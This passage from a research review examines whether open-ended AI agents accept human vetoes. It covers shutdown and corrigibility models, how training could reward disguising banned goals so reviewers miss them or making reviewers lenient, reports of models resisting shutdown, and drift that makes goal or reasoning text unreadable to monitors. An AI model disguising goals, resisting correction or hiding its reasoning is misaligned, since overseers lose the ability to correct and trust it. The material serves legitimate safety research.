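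The conclusion is correct for an observer who stops learning. But a real supervisor would normally keep watching, and the definition doesn't determine how well that supervisor would do. Two loss functions show why. Suppose first that the loss on artifact T, after seeing t artifacts, is T − t. The loss rises with T, so the system is novel, and falls as t increases, so the system is learnable. For a supervisor who keeps watching, the loss on the next artifact, where T = t + 1, is always 1, so the supervisor's predictions of the next artifact never get worse.

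Now suppose the loss is T − t/2. It rises with T and falls with t, so this system is open-ended too. The loss on the next artifact is t/2 + 1, which grows without limit. The supervisor learns something from every artifact but does worse on each new one.

A third function, 1/t − 1/T, meets both conditions and gives an even more favourable result than T − t. The loss on the next artifact shrinks towards zero. A supervisor who stopped learning after 100 artifacts would never have a loss above 0.01, however long the system ran, because each new surprise can be smaller than the last.

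| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss on the next one if ℓ = T − t | If ℓ = T − t/2 | If ℓ = 1/t − 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1 | 51 | 0.0001 |

The difference affects how often a supervisor has to check the agent's artifacts. Suppose the supervisor can judge an artifact reliably only when the loss is 10 or less. If the loss is T − t, a supervisor who updates after every ten artifacts can judge all of them. If it is T − t/2, even a supervisor who updates after every artifact can't reliably judge any after the nineteenth, because the loss reaches 10.5 on the twentieth. Whether a particular agent is more like the first case or the second is an empirical question, because an open-ended agent could be like either.

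Prediction is also a demanding test of oversight. A person can veto a proposed goal without having guessed it in advance, just as a mathematician may be able to check a proof they couldn't have predicted. But they need to understand what the goal would lead the agent to do, which may be much easier for "Craft 1 stone pickaxe" than for a long research plan.

Unpredictable behavior is also not necessarily harmful. AlphaGo made moves that experts thought very unlikely, but those moves could only affect the result of a game. A program that deletes the same important folder every night is predictable and does a lot of damage. Sheth and colleagues have a stronger case when they discuss agents that make scientific discoveries, since one unforeseen discovery could help someone create a dangerous biological agent. The risk there comes from the combination of how much damage a discovery could do and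 how hard it is to predict.

They also contrast open-ended AI with systems that have a fixed reward, which gives people some basis for predicting what the system will do. Their definition doesn't support this contrast, because AlphaGo had a fixed reward and still counts as open-ended. People could not predict its individual moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. If an agent keeps writing new goals, people may also be unable to predict what it will try to do, which is a better reason for concern than novelty alone.

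### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety can't be something an evaluator establishes once, before release. Let h(T) be the harm that artifact T would cause. The risk R(t, T) is the harm that an evaluator expects from it, given what they know at time t, and the artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no greater than a threshold ε. A certificate fails if there are two future artifacts, T₁ and a later T₂, for which

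R(t, T₁) ≤ ε but R(t, T₂) > ε.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.05, and an agent's goals might carry a risk of 0.01 next month and 0.20 next year. A certificate based on next month's goals would be misleading about next year's, although it would be sound for the goals it covered. Sheth and colleagues give a parallel formula for alignment that replaces expected harm with a score for how well an artifact fits human values.

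These formulas define what it would mean for a certificate to fail, but they don't prove that every open-ended system will reach that point. Sheth and colleagues make this point about the alignment version, which needs a notion of human values that novelty and learnability don't provide. The safety version similarly needs a measure of harm. If every artifact is a harmless Go policy, h is always zero and the certificate never expires, even though the system is open-ended.

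The formula also leaves out a more worrying case, in which the estimated risk of next year's goals is below 0.05 too and the evaluator discovers the error only when the goals arrive. No formula based on present knowledge can rule this out. In the case the formula does describe, both risks are based on what the evaluator knows at time t, so an evaluator who calculated the risk of next year's goals would already see that they were too dangerous.

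The practical advice is still sound. A certificate for an agent that keeps changing should state which abilities, tools and period it covers, and someone should retest the agent when any of these change. Ordinary software needs this too, but the need is more pressing for an open-ended agent because it causes many of the changes itself.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues go further and propose an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is how quickly a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system respects its constraints and avoids harm. They write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They present this as a structural fact about open-ended AI, but don't derive it from the definition or measure the trade-off. Their main example is the OpenClaw ecosystem, which grew rapidly and was found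 to have security flaws. This shows that one project expanded faster than its safeguards.

It is fairly easy to accept that a system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once. The claim that any improvement in two must damage the third is much stronger, and probably false. For example, fixing a fault that both slowed an agent down and let it skip a safety check would improve speed and safety without making the agent's goals less original. The kind of trade-off Sheth and colleagues describe would apply only once developers had made all such improvements.

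A limited version of the argument holds if a person has to review every goal. Suppose an agent proposes 100 goals a day and each takes three minutes to review, which adds up to five hours. If the goals become more unusual and take six minutes each, reviewing them takes ten hours. A reviewer with an eight-hour day must then limit the agent to 80 goals, ask for more familiar ones or let some through unread. With a second reviewer, or a reliable check that takes half as long, the agent can propose 100 unusual goals a day and have all of them reviewed.

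## Formal models of when an agent would accept or resist a veto

A second reviewer helps only if the agent waits for a decision and drops the goals that reviewers reject. Researchers have modeled mathematically when an agent would do this, mostly for the simpler case of a person switching the agent off. They can use these models to work out how an agent with given aims and a given way of learning would behave, but not to find out which aims a real agent has.

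### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that has a plan and a person who can stop it. The plan is worth some amount U to the person. The robot wants to maximise U but doesn't know what it is, and has three options:

- Carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the plan and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

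Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The robot therefore waits to serve its own aim, without needing a rule that tells it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a person, waiting is never the worse choice and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

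If the person chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting yields 0.5 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.5 × p × (−6) = 5 − 8p. When p is above 0.375, this is less than the 2 that the robot would get by bypassing the person.

The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer human errors it will tolerate. If it is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting yields 8.4 and waiting yields 9 − 9.6p, where p is the human's error rate, so waiting is worse than acting when p is above 0.0625. A robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs. Refusing to defer can be reasonable. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

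Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. This is a concern for open-ended agents, which may choose among thousands of goals.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out the plan's value and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Carey's objection that an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right aims to resist shutdown. For instance, a robot that has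 read a report the person hasn't seen might expect them to reject a good plan.

### When the score is learning progress

The robot defers because the person's decision is evidence about the quantity it wants to maximise. This reason may vanish for an agent that scores goals by its own learning progress. A veto on growing plants wouldn't show that the agent would learn less from it than predicted, since the person might only want the greenhouse left alone. If the agent expects a learning progress of 0.30 from growing plants and an 80% chance of approval, the expected value is 0.30 for acting at once and 0.24 for waiting.

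The agent measures learning progress for itself, so it isn't uncertain about its aim in the way the robot is. Its predictions may be wrong, but a veto usually isn't evidence that they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cover the case where the person's choice is unrelated to U. The value of waiting is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't be higher than the better of the two.

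The agent could again have reason to defer if reviewers knew something about what it is able to learn. In Gaven and colleagues' text world, a reviewer who blocked the impossible goals would have saved the agent a lot of wasted practice. The game also assumes that the agent compares waiting for review with bypassing it. An agent that samples goals in proportion to learning progress makes no such comparison, so it might never resist a veto even if it has no reason to defer.

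Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty about how to achieve a goal doesn't make an agent accept a veto. They imagine an agent built to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

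Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most aims would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent lets people alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure people can still correct it after it changes itself or builds new systems.

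An agent with a shutdown button is a simple model of a small part of the veto problem. The agent maximises utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. A designer could reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right reward is hard to choose. If the agent expects a utility of 5 from continuing to run, a shutdown reward of 0 gives it a reason to stop people pressing the button. A reward of 10 gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

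Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, explored the idea of an agent that doesn't care which of these happens. Soares and colleagues analysed a version that adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Here U_N is the agent's normal utility, U_S is its utility for shutting down properly, a is the action it takes before anyone decides whether to press the button, and E is an average over what might happen. The correction makes up for any utility the agent expects to lose through shutdown and takes away any it expects to gain. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and won't give up even a little utility just to make a press more or less likely.

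Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws in this approach. One is that the agent won't make even a tiny sacrifice to keep its shutdown button working either. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it has no reason to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. This flaw would matter a great deal for agents like Voyager that constantly write new programs for themselves.

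The other flaw is that the agent can gain by controlling when the button gets pressed. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it gets 5 on average if it only watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that received similar compensation for vetoed goals would gain by getting its least promising goals vetoed.

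None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes another approach, giving a shutdown instruction strict priority so that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it. This priority has to be limited to obeying the instruction, because an agent told to preserve its shutdown ability above all else might, as Soares and colleagues warned, waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that ability.

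*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. This method would suit an agent driven by learning progress better than the off-switch game does, because it doesn't require the agent to try to satisfy people.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being corrigible does not guarantee that an agent is beneficial, or vice versa. An agent that obeys every veto can still do harm if its reviewers approve harmful goals.

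### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues considered:

- An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it. This assumes that the agent has fairly consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.
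- An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will usually prefer one or the other.
- A patient agent will sometimes give up something now in order to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are consistent and cover every pair, the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed. The third theorem suggests a trade-off, because an agent needs patience to carry out long plans.

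Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but may still drop it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to shut down once asked, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous and because the agent may care about people's wishes. Thorstad also mentions experiments in which some language models resisted shutdown, but considers them weak evidence that models would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

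This reply works well for an agent that gives some weight to what people want. It works much less well for an agent that scores goals purely by learning progress, because a veto doesn't change its estimate of the score and the agent has no other reason to care about the veto. Developers could train such an agent to dislike interfering with vetoes, but Thornley doubts they could become confident that the dislike was strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation.

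Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds where agents collected coins. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad objects that these agents would keep choosing the short run half the time, however many coins the long one offered. This training also wouldn't cover most vetoes of goals, because a person who rejects one goal usually leaves the agent running for just as long, and the agent still has preferences between runs of the same length.

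### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid vetoes by trial and error, without any planning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The expected reward for going out is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider carrying boxes more important.

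Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They compared Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms that estimate the future reward from each action. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available at the next step, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, even if a person forced it. Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but Sarsa can be made so by using the action its own policy would have chosen. The proofs assume that interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore.

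Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly towards higher reward can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one of these methods, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible, though it adds that a simple change can sometimes fix this. Developers often use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so Q-learning's safe interruptibility may not carry over to agents built on those models.

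*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any system that changes or blocks an agent's actions. A method that only searches for the policy with the highest total reward has an incentive to get around the blocks. It may favour situations with less oversight, or produce a policy that merely looks acceptable to the overseer. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block some of its actions.

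Q-learning ignores the blocks, so an agent that learned to choose goals this way wouldn't resist a veto. But it would keep proposing the goals that people had banned.

### What a veto costs a learning agent

A small example shows how a veto could affect training. An agent has three goals, with learning progress of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and chooses each with probability proportional to its learning progress. These numbers add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities. The average progress per round is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

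A person now bans the first goal. If the agent chooses again from the other two, it picks them 60% and 40% of the time, and its average progress is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26 per round. This is 0.12 lower than before the ban, a drop of about a third. If the agent instead lost the whole round each time its choice was vetoed, the average would fall to 0.13.

This loss puts pressure on the agent only if something in its training responds to it. The formula that samples the goals doesn't learn, so it will keep sampling from the goals that remain. Voyager's training wouldn't respond either, because GPT-4's weights never changed, although a list of past vetoes in the prompt might affect which goals it proposed.

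The situation is different if developers train the goal generator to produce more learning progress per round. Suppose the generator happens to word the banned goal in a way that a reviewer fails to recognise. What it learns from this depends on how training treats the vetoed rounds:

| Treatment of a vetoed round | Reward for proposing the banned goal openly | Reward if a disguised version gets through |
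|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent chooses again and the result counts | 0.26 on average | 0.5 |
| Left out of training | No reward and no update | 0.5 |
| Credited with the predicted progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generator scored separately, before review | Unaffected by the veto | Unaffected by the approval |

With either of the first two treatments, training favours the disguise over the open proposal. If vetoed rounds are left out of training, the generator never learns that a veto lowers its reward. This is enough to stop training from favouring the disguise if reviewers catch every disguised goal. But a disguised goal that they miss earns 0.5, while permitted goals average 0.26, so training will still encourage disguise.

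Leaving rounds out can also distort what an agent learns. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two options worth about 1/2 and 1/3 (ignoring a small discount for delay). People interrupt the second option whenever it leads to a certain state, and delete those attempts. The remaining attempts make the second option look worth about 2/3, so the agent switches to it, even though it is worse, and gets interrupted more often. The same problem would arise if people stopped goals partway through because the goals were going badly, and left those attempts out. A veto made before the agent has tried a goal, and based only on the proposal, doesn't delete any results.

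Crediting a vetoed goal with its predicted progress removes the advantage of disguising the goal, but it has a weakness much like the one in utility indifference. Nobody tests the prediction for a vetoed goal. If the generator can influence these predictions, it could earn a high reward by proposing goals that sound very instructive but reviewers are certain to reject.

Scoring proposals separately from the veto looks safest here. Developers could, for example, score proposals for clarity and variety before a reviewer sees them, so that the veto wouldn't affect the generator's reward. They would have to avoid using the reviewer's approval as the score, since this would reward the generator for making goals look acceptable.

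### Hidden incentives

Separate scoring can still fail if another part of the training process selects for total progress. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Similarly, a goal-setting agent could get more goals approved by making its reviewers more lenient.

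Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. A common way to hide one is to reward the learner only for the present step, so it gains nothing from changing its future inputs. They tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next step's reward by 1. A short-sighted learner should never cooperate, and ordinary policy-gradient learners passed the test.

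Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learned only from its immediate reward. Q-learning sometimes failed in the same way without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, because its tendency to repeat actions made cooperation seem immediately rewarding.

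In the veto example, learning progress would be 0.38 for an agent that always got the banned goal through and 0.26 for one that respected the ban. An outer loop that selected agents by learning progress would copy the first, even if neither agent's own training had rewarded it for avoiding vetoes. Developers who build several versions of an agent and keep the fastest learner would be making the same selection by hand.

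Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefited the next learner. This brought cooperation down to near the original level in most of the simple tests, but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. The equivalent for a goal-setting agent would be to rotate its reviewers. The agent would then gain less from winning over any one reviewer, but it could still disguise a goal well enough to fool them all.

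## Experiments on whether goal language keeps its ordinary meaning

An agent may disguise a goal to get it past a reviewer, but training can also change what the agent's words mean without any intent to deceive. Suppose training rewards an agent for the total food it grows, and the agent grows more by planting wheat whenever its goal generator writes "plant carrots". Training will strengthen that habit, and the agent will plant wheat when a reviewer has approved planting carrots.

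Semantic drift occurs when a trained system comes to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. Ungrammatical text is a separate problem and is easier to notice. A third problem is clear text in quantities that nobody can read. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to set problems for another, and the process produced over 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 38 years to read them all. Reviewers can read a sample instead, but this works only if the words in the sample mean what they seem to.

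### Early translation and picture games

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used a translation game to study how language changes during training. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and another translated that English into German. After both had learned from ordinary translations, the researchers trained them together, rewarding the first agent only for helping the second produce the right German.

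On BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, the German improved from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Some messages became repetitive, with "table" six times in a row. One version of the system used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

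Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on this drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent, so that its English couldn't change, and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.4.

They also rewarded the first agent for English that a separate language model scored as likely. This raised the English score to 21.6, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. An extra reward for matching the picture behind each caption raised the score to 23.7. With a language model trained on captions as well, the English score reached 26.2, almost its original level, and the German score reached 27.9. Keeping the English ordinary therefore improved the translations in this game.

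Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separated three kinds of drift and proposed a measure for each:

- **Structural drift** makes text less fluent or grammatical. They measured how likely a general language model found each message.
- **Semantic drift** makes text a worse description of its subject. They measured how likely a message was given the picture, and how many words it shared with human captions.
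- **Pragmatic drift** gives a message a meaning that the agents share but a person wouldn't recognise. They compared how often the trained listener and a human listener understood it.

In one game, a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes and a listener had to pick the right one. A speaker that had never learned a human language succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but people who got the same messages did no better than chance.

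Pragmatic drift also appeared when the speaker could only choose among true captions that people had written. When training changed how the speaker chose captions but did not change either agent's vision network, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training changed the vision networks too, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one, so the agents had apparently agreed on some extra meaning. Even a fixed list of human-written goals could therefore acquire private meanings for a goal-setting agent if training changed both how the agent chose from the list and how it responded.

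### Instructors and executors

Of these experiments, the one in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) is closest to goal-setting. An instructor writes a subgoal in ordinary language and an executor turns it into actions, much as a goal generator and a policy do. Jacob and colleagues first analysed a game simple enough to solve exactly.

The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then presses a button. Both agents get a reward if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message in its ordinary sense, and q the probability that the executor presses the button the message names. They succeed if both follow ordinary usage or both reverse it, so the probability of success is

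pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Training gradually adjusts each agent to succeed more often. Apart from a constant that affects only the speed, p changes at the rate q − ½ and q changes at the rate p − ½. Adding these shows that p + q − 1 changes at a rate equal to itself. If it starts above zero, it grows until both agents always follow ordinary usage. If it starts below zero, it falls until both always reverse ordinary usage, so that "push red" means "press blue", and they get the same perfect score as agents that follow it.

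An executor that starts out mostly right can therefore end up entirely wrong. If q is 0.7 and p is 0.2, the sum is 0.9, so the meanings reverse. The instructor usually sends the wrong message, and the executor learns to do the opposite of what it hears. If p were 0.4, the sum would be 1.1 and the words would keep their meanings.

Jacob and colleagues then added another task, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors share one executor. If the instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel at first, so the executor stays the same while each instructor learns to use words the way the executor already understands them. Jacob and colleagues proved that an executor with q above ½ then always ends up following ordinary usage.

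The proof depends on the instructors starting out alike. If q is 0.7, and the first instructor says "push red" for a triangle 10% of the time while the second does so 50% of the time, the same equations lead to reversed meanings. The tasks are also exact opposites, which real tasks rarely are.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in a harder setting, MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units such as archers and dragons, and try to destroy the opponent's base. Their instructor chose from the 500 most common instructions in a set of 5,392 games played by pairs of people. It couldn't write anything ungrammatical, so only the meaning of its instructions could drift.

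Both agents first learned to imitate people and then trained together, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. Some executors trained under a single set of rules. Others trained under three sets, with a separate instructor for each. The sets differed in how well each kind of unit fought the others. Jacob and colleagues later paired the executors with an instructor that had only imitated people, so it still used words in their ordinary sense. The table gives win rates under the original rules.

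| Executor's training | Win rate with its own instructor | Win rate with the imitating instructor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 |
| One set, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 |
| Three sets, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 |

The imitating instructor was also a worse strategist, so the gap does not measure drift alone. Training on three sets of rules helped, but it also gave the executor three times as many games. The fairest comparison is with an executor that played the same total number of games under one set, which reduces the advantage with the imitating instructor to 1.5 points (60.7% against 59.2%). The advantage was between 2.4 and 4.2 points in three further tests with instructors trained under unfamiliar rules. The variety of rules seems to have helped slightly beyond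 the extra practice.

Jacob and colleagues also ordered the executors to build particular units and recorded what they built. For each unit, they calculated the probability that the executor built something else, then added up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained under one set of rules and 1.98 for the one trained under three. Each unit can add at most 1 and the game has only a handful of units, so even the better executor often built the wrong thing. They gave no equivalent figure for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may not be drift.

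Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is why the word for swordsman drifted more than the others. In the simple game, neither meaning led to more reward than the other, but here the wrong one did.

### Reasoning models trained on correct answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how this affects the reasoning text. They compared this reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples.

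They define a model's drift as its average divergence from human language over many prompts x:

D = Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)].

Here z is the reasoning, y is the answer, P is the probability that people would write them, and π is the probability that the model would. Drift is zero if P and π match, and very large if the model almost never writes things that people would. Nobody can calculate P, but Sullivan and Koller still proved results about it.

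Rewarding only the answer provably sets no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from the way people write. The model could gradually shift to the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer, without its reward ever falling. Supervised training does set a limit, because the worked examples stay the same. This part of the theory is convincing, but it establishes what training allows rather than what it usually produces.

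Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and concluded that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get more capable models. The proof doesn't support this conclusion well, because a model can drift by their definition just by answering better. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model's reasoning matches theirs word for word. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is wrong 0.01% of the time, its drift is 0.60, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer.

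Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that wrote the usual mistaken reasoning and then gave the right answer must have changed what the reasoning meant. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words. Sullivan and Koller haven't tested this theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's finding that penalising a model for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but hurt its performance. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they constrained English, so the effect on performance probably depends on the task and the constraint.

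Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs of each method per model. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked other language models, which had not seen the question, to guess the answer the reasoning would reach. Better guesses suggest more readable reasoning. This test builds on one by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

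Reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than supervised training in Llama (a total difference of −0.24) and Gemma (−0.17), but not in Qwen (+0.02). These differences changed little when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model wrote "the cost of the dog" when it meant the cost of grooming the dog. Runs that started from the same Llama or Gemma model were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

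Sullivan and Koller propose that drift occurs when a model has to discover a new way to solve a problem. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, though it often kept writing after giving the answer. Llama could solve about 8% and Gemma about 3%. The results fit this explanation, but with only three models, other differences between them could also explain the results. The comparison was also with models that had learned from clear worked solutions, not with the models before training, so some of the difference may come from supervised training making reasoning clearer.

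According to Sullivan and Koller, a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found nonsensical passages in leading models' reasoning. Performance fell when Jose removed the passages, which suggested that the models were using them.

One of Jose's main results has since failed to replicate. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the test on DeepSeek's R1 using a different company's copy of the model. The average illegibility score, judged by another AI model, was 2.3, compared with 4.3 in the original. Only 0.5% of responses scored 5 or more, down from 35%, and the more readable copy answered more questions correctly. Jose agreed that a faulty set-up had probably contaminated the original results and that those results didn't support some of the paper's claims, but still thought that models might get some use out of illegible reasoning.

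Illegible reasoning is not just an artefact, however. A discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that such text has appeared in OpenAI models but is hard to reproduce in open ones, and that AI judges have limited ability to detect it.

Readable text can also be incomplete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore score legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A goal description could likewise be clear but omit an important part of the goal or misreport what the agent goes on to do.

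### When self-written goals should drift

How likely an agent's goal language is to drift depends on whether reward training changes the goal text, whether the components that interpret the goals learn at the same time, and whether anything ties the words to ordinary language. In an autotelic agent, those components are mainly the policy and the achievement test.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that clearly meets the first two conditions. One part writes problems and another solves them. Both learn from reward, and they share weights. If both came to use a word with an unusual meaning, the change might not lower their reward.

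Training with a listener that never changes reduces the danger that words will lose their ordinary meaning, but doesn't remove it. Lazaridou and colleagues trained several speakers this way. One succeeded 93% of the time with the listener and 86% with people, which suggests that it had learned some of the listener's quirks.

Keeping the goal writer fixed doesn't stop a policy from misreading goals either, if misreading them increases its reward. It did in MiniRTS because the reward was for winning, not for following the instruction. Many autotelic agents are instead rewarded for passing the achievement test. An agent told to plant carrots then gains nothing by planting wheat, as long as the test still checks for carrots. The achievement test may therefore do more than any other part of the system to preserve the ordinary meaning of goal language. In LMA3, the kitchen-world agent that Colas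 and colleagues built, a pretrained language model writes the goals and also supplies their reward functions. If that model stays fixed, the policy gains little by inventing new meanings, except where a test is loose.

Open-ended agents practise many goals, which should also help, but the benefit in Jacob and colleagues' experiments came from using the same words for different purposes. An agent that grows both plants and animals has two reasons to keep the ordinary meaning of "grow". A word that appears in only one goal lacks this protection. Modern language models have also already learned common words well, which would be enough to prevent drift in the simple signalling game. Drift is probably most likely for rare words and for words that would earn more reward with another meaning.

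When a frozen language model writes the goals, as GPT-4 did for Voyager, the meanings of its words can't drift through changes to its weights. The model may still coin private names in its memory. In *Is this machine playing?*, an Eko agent planned to hop around its "sentinels", eight cubes it had named itself. A supervisor can look up such a name if the agent has recorded what it refers to, but can't do this for a meaning that has changed inside a network.

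When Bailey and colleagues froze the model that set the problems, however, the model solving them soon learned all it could from those problems and stopped improving. Developers who want an agent to keep learning will therefore be tempted to train its goal generator.

### Evidence from long runs

No published study appears to have tracked an agent's self-written goals over a long run and tested whether their words kept the same meaning. The nearest evidence comes from Bailey and colleagues, whose system wrote theorems for itself to prove over about 200 rounds of training. It wrote them in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks each proof. Lean's symbols have fixed definitions, so their meaning couldn't change, but the theorems could still get worse.

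The theorems got worse when the problem-setter's reward depended only on how hard they were to prove. The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, and the conclusions became long and convoluted. Bailey and colleagues prevented this by adding a guide, a frozen copy of the model that scored each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the system hadn't yet solved. With the guide, the share with an "or" stayed close to that in the original problems. The full system's estimated ceiling on problems solved was also 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. People had helped shape the guide by reading theorems from a long trial run and telling it which flaws to mark down.

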